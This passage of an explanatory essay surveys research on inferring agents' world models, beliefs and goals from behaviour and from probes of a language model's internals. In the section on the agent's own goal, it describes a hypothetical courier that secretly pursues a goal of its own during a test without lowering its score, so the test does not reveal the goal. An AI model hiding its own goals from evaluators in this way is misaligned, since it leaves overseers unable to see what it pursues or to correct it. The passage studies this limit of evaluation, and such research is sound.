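If p is 0.9, the better bet wins 90% of the time and the worse bet 10%. An agent that always made the worse bet would have a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89. An agent with a regret of 0.05 makes the worse bet about 6% of the time. If p is 0.5, both bets are equally good and the regret is always zero.

Because regret is proportional to w, the observer only needs to know the agent's average regret over many tests, whereas Richens and colleagues needed a limit on failure for every goal the observer uses. Nayebi shows that in a fully observed environment, the average error in the extracted probabilities is at most about 1.7/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret, apart from a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of attempts in each goal. Longer goals reduce the 1.7/√n term but not the regret term.

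Bets also show what an agent must remember. Suppose a courier passes a sign that says whether the bridge ahead is open, then reaches a crossroads that looks the same in either case. Driving on gets the courier across the river with probability 0.9 if the sign said "open" and 0.1 if it said "closed". A courier who has forgotten the sign must have the same probability, q, of betting on getting across in both cases. The regret is 0.89 × (1 − q) if the sign said "open" and 0.89 × q if it said "closed", so the average of the two is about 0.44 whatever q is.

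Suppose we test a courier on many pairs of histories that end with the same observation, and its average regret is only 0.02. Then, in at most 4.5% of the cases, the courier's memory could have merged two histories that call for opposite bets at these odds. The courier does not need to keep any other histories apart to bet well.

Good betting does not reveal an event's probability, because the best bet is the same at 0.6 as at 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bets agree on every test although some of the probabilities differ. An observer can estimate the probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent should switch to the lottery when its chance of winning exceeds the event's probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the estimates have a root-mean-square error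 of at most 0.05.

Two competent agents can still have different memories, since one may also remember the colour of every door it has passed. Nayebi therefore considers agents that keep only the distinctions the tests require. If two such agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and the tests cover every relevant pair of histories, their memories group the histories in the same way. The memories are then isomorphic, meaning that each can be translated into the other and back, though the translation may be extremely complicated. The result resembles the quotient of an LTS, the smallest bisimilar system, except that here the choice of tests determines which histories count as equivalent.

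### Matching the world without copying it

Neuroscientists and philosophers have a similar dispute about whether brains copy the world. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input using a model of the environment. Some supporters say this model reproduces the environment's structure, while critics reply that it can be much simpler than the world. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) uses coalgebras to make part of the critics' argument precise.

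A coalgebra is a general form of state-based system, made up of a set of states and a function that gives everything that can happen in one step from each state. For an LTS, the function gives a set of pairs, each containing an action and a next state. For a Moore machine, it gives the state's output and a next state for each input. For a probabilistic system, it gives a distribution over next states. The same definitions of equivalence then apply to all these systems.

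A homomorphism is a function that maps the states of one system to the states of another and preserves their steps. Mapping a state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step first and then mapping. A homomorphism that reaches every state of the second system is called a model. For example, we can map both states of the clock Tock to the only state of the clock Tick. Every step of Tock then corresponds to a step of Tick, although Tick has half as many states.

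Two systems can also be equivalent when neither maps onto the other in this way. A clock that loops through two states and one that loops through three both tick for ever. There is no homomorphism from either to the other, but both map onto Tick. In general, we can compare systems through a final coalgebra, which contains every possible behaviour exactly once. Every system of the same kind has a unique homomorphism into it, and two states are behaviourally equivalent if they map to the same element. For the kinds of system considered in *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, behavioural equivalence agrees with bisimilarity.

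A brain's model could therefore generate the same observations as the environment forever despite having a different structure, and the brain would have no prediction errors to correct. This analysis covers perception and leaves the brain's choice of actions for later work.

*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem for robots in deterministic environments. A robot is free of surprise if its internal state always determines what its sensors will read. If the combined system of robot and environment can get from any state to any other, the robot is free of surprise exactly when its internal system is bisimilar to the environment.

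The robot's internal system and its environment need not be isomorphic. In a ring of four identical rooms, a robot with one internal state is never surprised. A robot that records every command and sensor reading is never surprised in any environment, because it is never in the same internal state twice. But if both systems are minimal, they are isomorphic. Weinstein and colleagues point out that a robot can know whether its own internal system is minimal but not whether the environment is.

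### What do agents with the same policy share?

In the extraction theorems, the observer calculates the world model from the agent's policy alone, so two agents with the same policy for every goal give the observer the same model. This applies to bisimilar deterministic agents if the labels include the goals they receive as well as their observations and actions. If we extend the planner and the lookup table from the previous section to accept any goal, they yield the same world model, and the observer cannot tell which of them contains a map.

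Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Levine likewise argues that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt does not show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

The theorems do show that a competent agent's policy must contain this information. However the table was filled in, its rows must fix the gate's probability to within the error bound. This result is weaker than a solution to the agent structure problem, which would have to show that the agent has an architecture with a separate model, goal and search. But it is stronger than older results in decision theory, which show how to describe a consistent agent as if it had certain beliefs and preferences. Richens and colleagues note that even an agent that acts completely at random may fit such a description, although it need not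 have learned anything. Their own theorem requires the agent to succeed in the actual environment.

Agents that yield the same world model may not be bisimilar. If the north and south roads to the gate are equally good, one perfect courier may always take the north road and another the south. An observer can tell them apart at once, but both have the same probability of achieving each goal and make the same choices between L and R.

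### Does extraction reveal the agent's own goal?

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. In planning, the task is to find a policy from a world model and a goal, and in inverse reinforcement learning it is to find the goal from a policy and a world model. In their problem, the task is to find the world model from a policy and a goal. The observer supplies the goal in every question, and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues it competently, so the result gives no information about what the agent would pursue without instructions.

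An agent can pursue a goal of its own during the test. Suppose an obedient courier also likes visiting address A. The test's goals have no deadline, so the courier can visit A between rings without reducing the probability of success. The observer uses only the first action, and so extracts the same model as from a courier who goes straight back to the gate. Someone who watched the whole journey would notice the visits, but would still have to infer the goal behind them, which is difficult for reasons that include goal–policy aliasing.

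Richens and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent only has to come close to maximising its probability of success according to its own world model, even if it fails in reality. The method then recovers that model, but the result depends on what the agent takes its instructions to mean. Suppose the gate opens 70% of the time. One courier understands the instructions but believes that the gate opens 30% of the time. Another knows the true figure but thinks "open" means "closed". Both start with R for k up to 29 and with L from 30 onwards, and then ring 100 times. An observer who assumes that both understood the instructions will conclude that both believe the gate opens 30% of the time.

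The original theorem excludes both couriers because they fail. When k is 50, they bet that the gate will open at most 50 times, which almost never happens. To infer what an unsuccessful agent believes, we have to assume something about its goal because, as Levine puts it, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even if we know an agent's goal and have seen the results of all its possible actions, we may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much we can predict. The paper assumes that the agent has a causal model of its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities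 for the results of each action in the environment where we observed it.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1, and the AI tries to make as many patients as possible recover. During training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. The observed results are as follows, as shares of all patients:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
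|---|---|---|
| Level 1, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| Level 1, does not recover | 20% | 0% |
| Level 0, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Level 0, does not recover | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 is better in training, with 60% of patients recovering instead of 40%. Now suppose doctors use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

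The second drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have been at level 1 anyway. These people give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at level 1. According to the AI's model, treatment 1 might cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 80 points better to 40 points worse, so we cannot rule out either choice.

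Bellot and colleagues show that the range is exact by constructing models that fit all the observations but lead to different choices. Two AIs with these models would make the same choices throughout training and different ones once the second drug was introduced, much as the couriers T and U behaved alike until a customer placed order y. Observing an AI in several environments narrows the range, because its model has to fit all of them.

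Sometimes the observations are enough to determine a grounded AI's choice. If 90% of patients in training had been at level 1, with treatment 1 curing everyone who received it and treatment 0 curing half, that group would give treatment 1 a lead of 45 percentage points in the overall cure rate. The other 10% of patients could reduce that lead by at most 10 points, so the AI would have to choose treatment 1.

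The range widens if the AI's goal differs slightly from the one we measure. Suppose that when the measured result is good, the AI's own measure of success agrees at least 90% of the time. We then know only that the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is between −64 and 82 points. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, every preference is possible. The same happens if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

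Some beliefs are even harder to infer. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the patient's result would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of observed behaviour can show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

### Looking inside a language model

If behaviour can't determine an agent's beliefs or goals, evidence from inside the agent may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both behavioural and internal evidence to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it tried to reach a goal square on a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from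 completely open to maze-like.

For each combination of size and wall density, Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path. Of the model's moves, 97.3% were correct on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference.

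Other grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. This behaviour is evidence of something like a goal the model wasn't instructed to pursue, but it could also come from habit or a mistaken belief that the key is useful.

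The researchers then looked for a representation of the grid inside the model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. On average, the probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They located the model and the goal only roughly, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids, and walls were harder to recover.

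With the decoded maps, Arghal and colleagues could ask whether an incorrect move would have been correct if the map were true:

| Grid size | Moves correct on the true grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Errors that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
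| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the errors made sense on the decoded map. The moves alone do not show whether the model had misread the grid or was not really trying to reach the goal. The probe results support the first explanation for many of the errors. They separate beliefs from goals, which Bellot and colleagues showed is often impossible from behaviour alone.

The evidence is limited because, with only four possible moves, some errors would fit an incorrect map by chance. At every size, the true grid also accounts for the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map does, so the decoded map is at best an incomplete record of what the model used. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more moves, but a looser standard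 would have that effect anyway.

After the model had reasoned, a probe for plans predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Accuracy in reading the map from the model's internal activity fell from 75% to 60%. Reasoning may therefore shift that activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's choices. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the chosen move. The experiment therefore did not show that the model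 uses the map to choose its moves.
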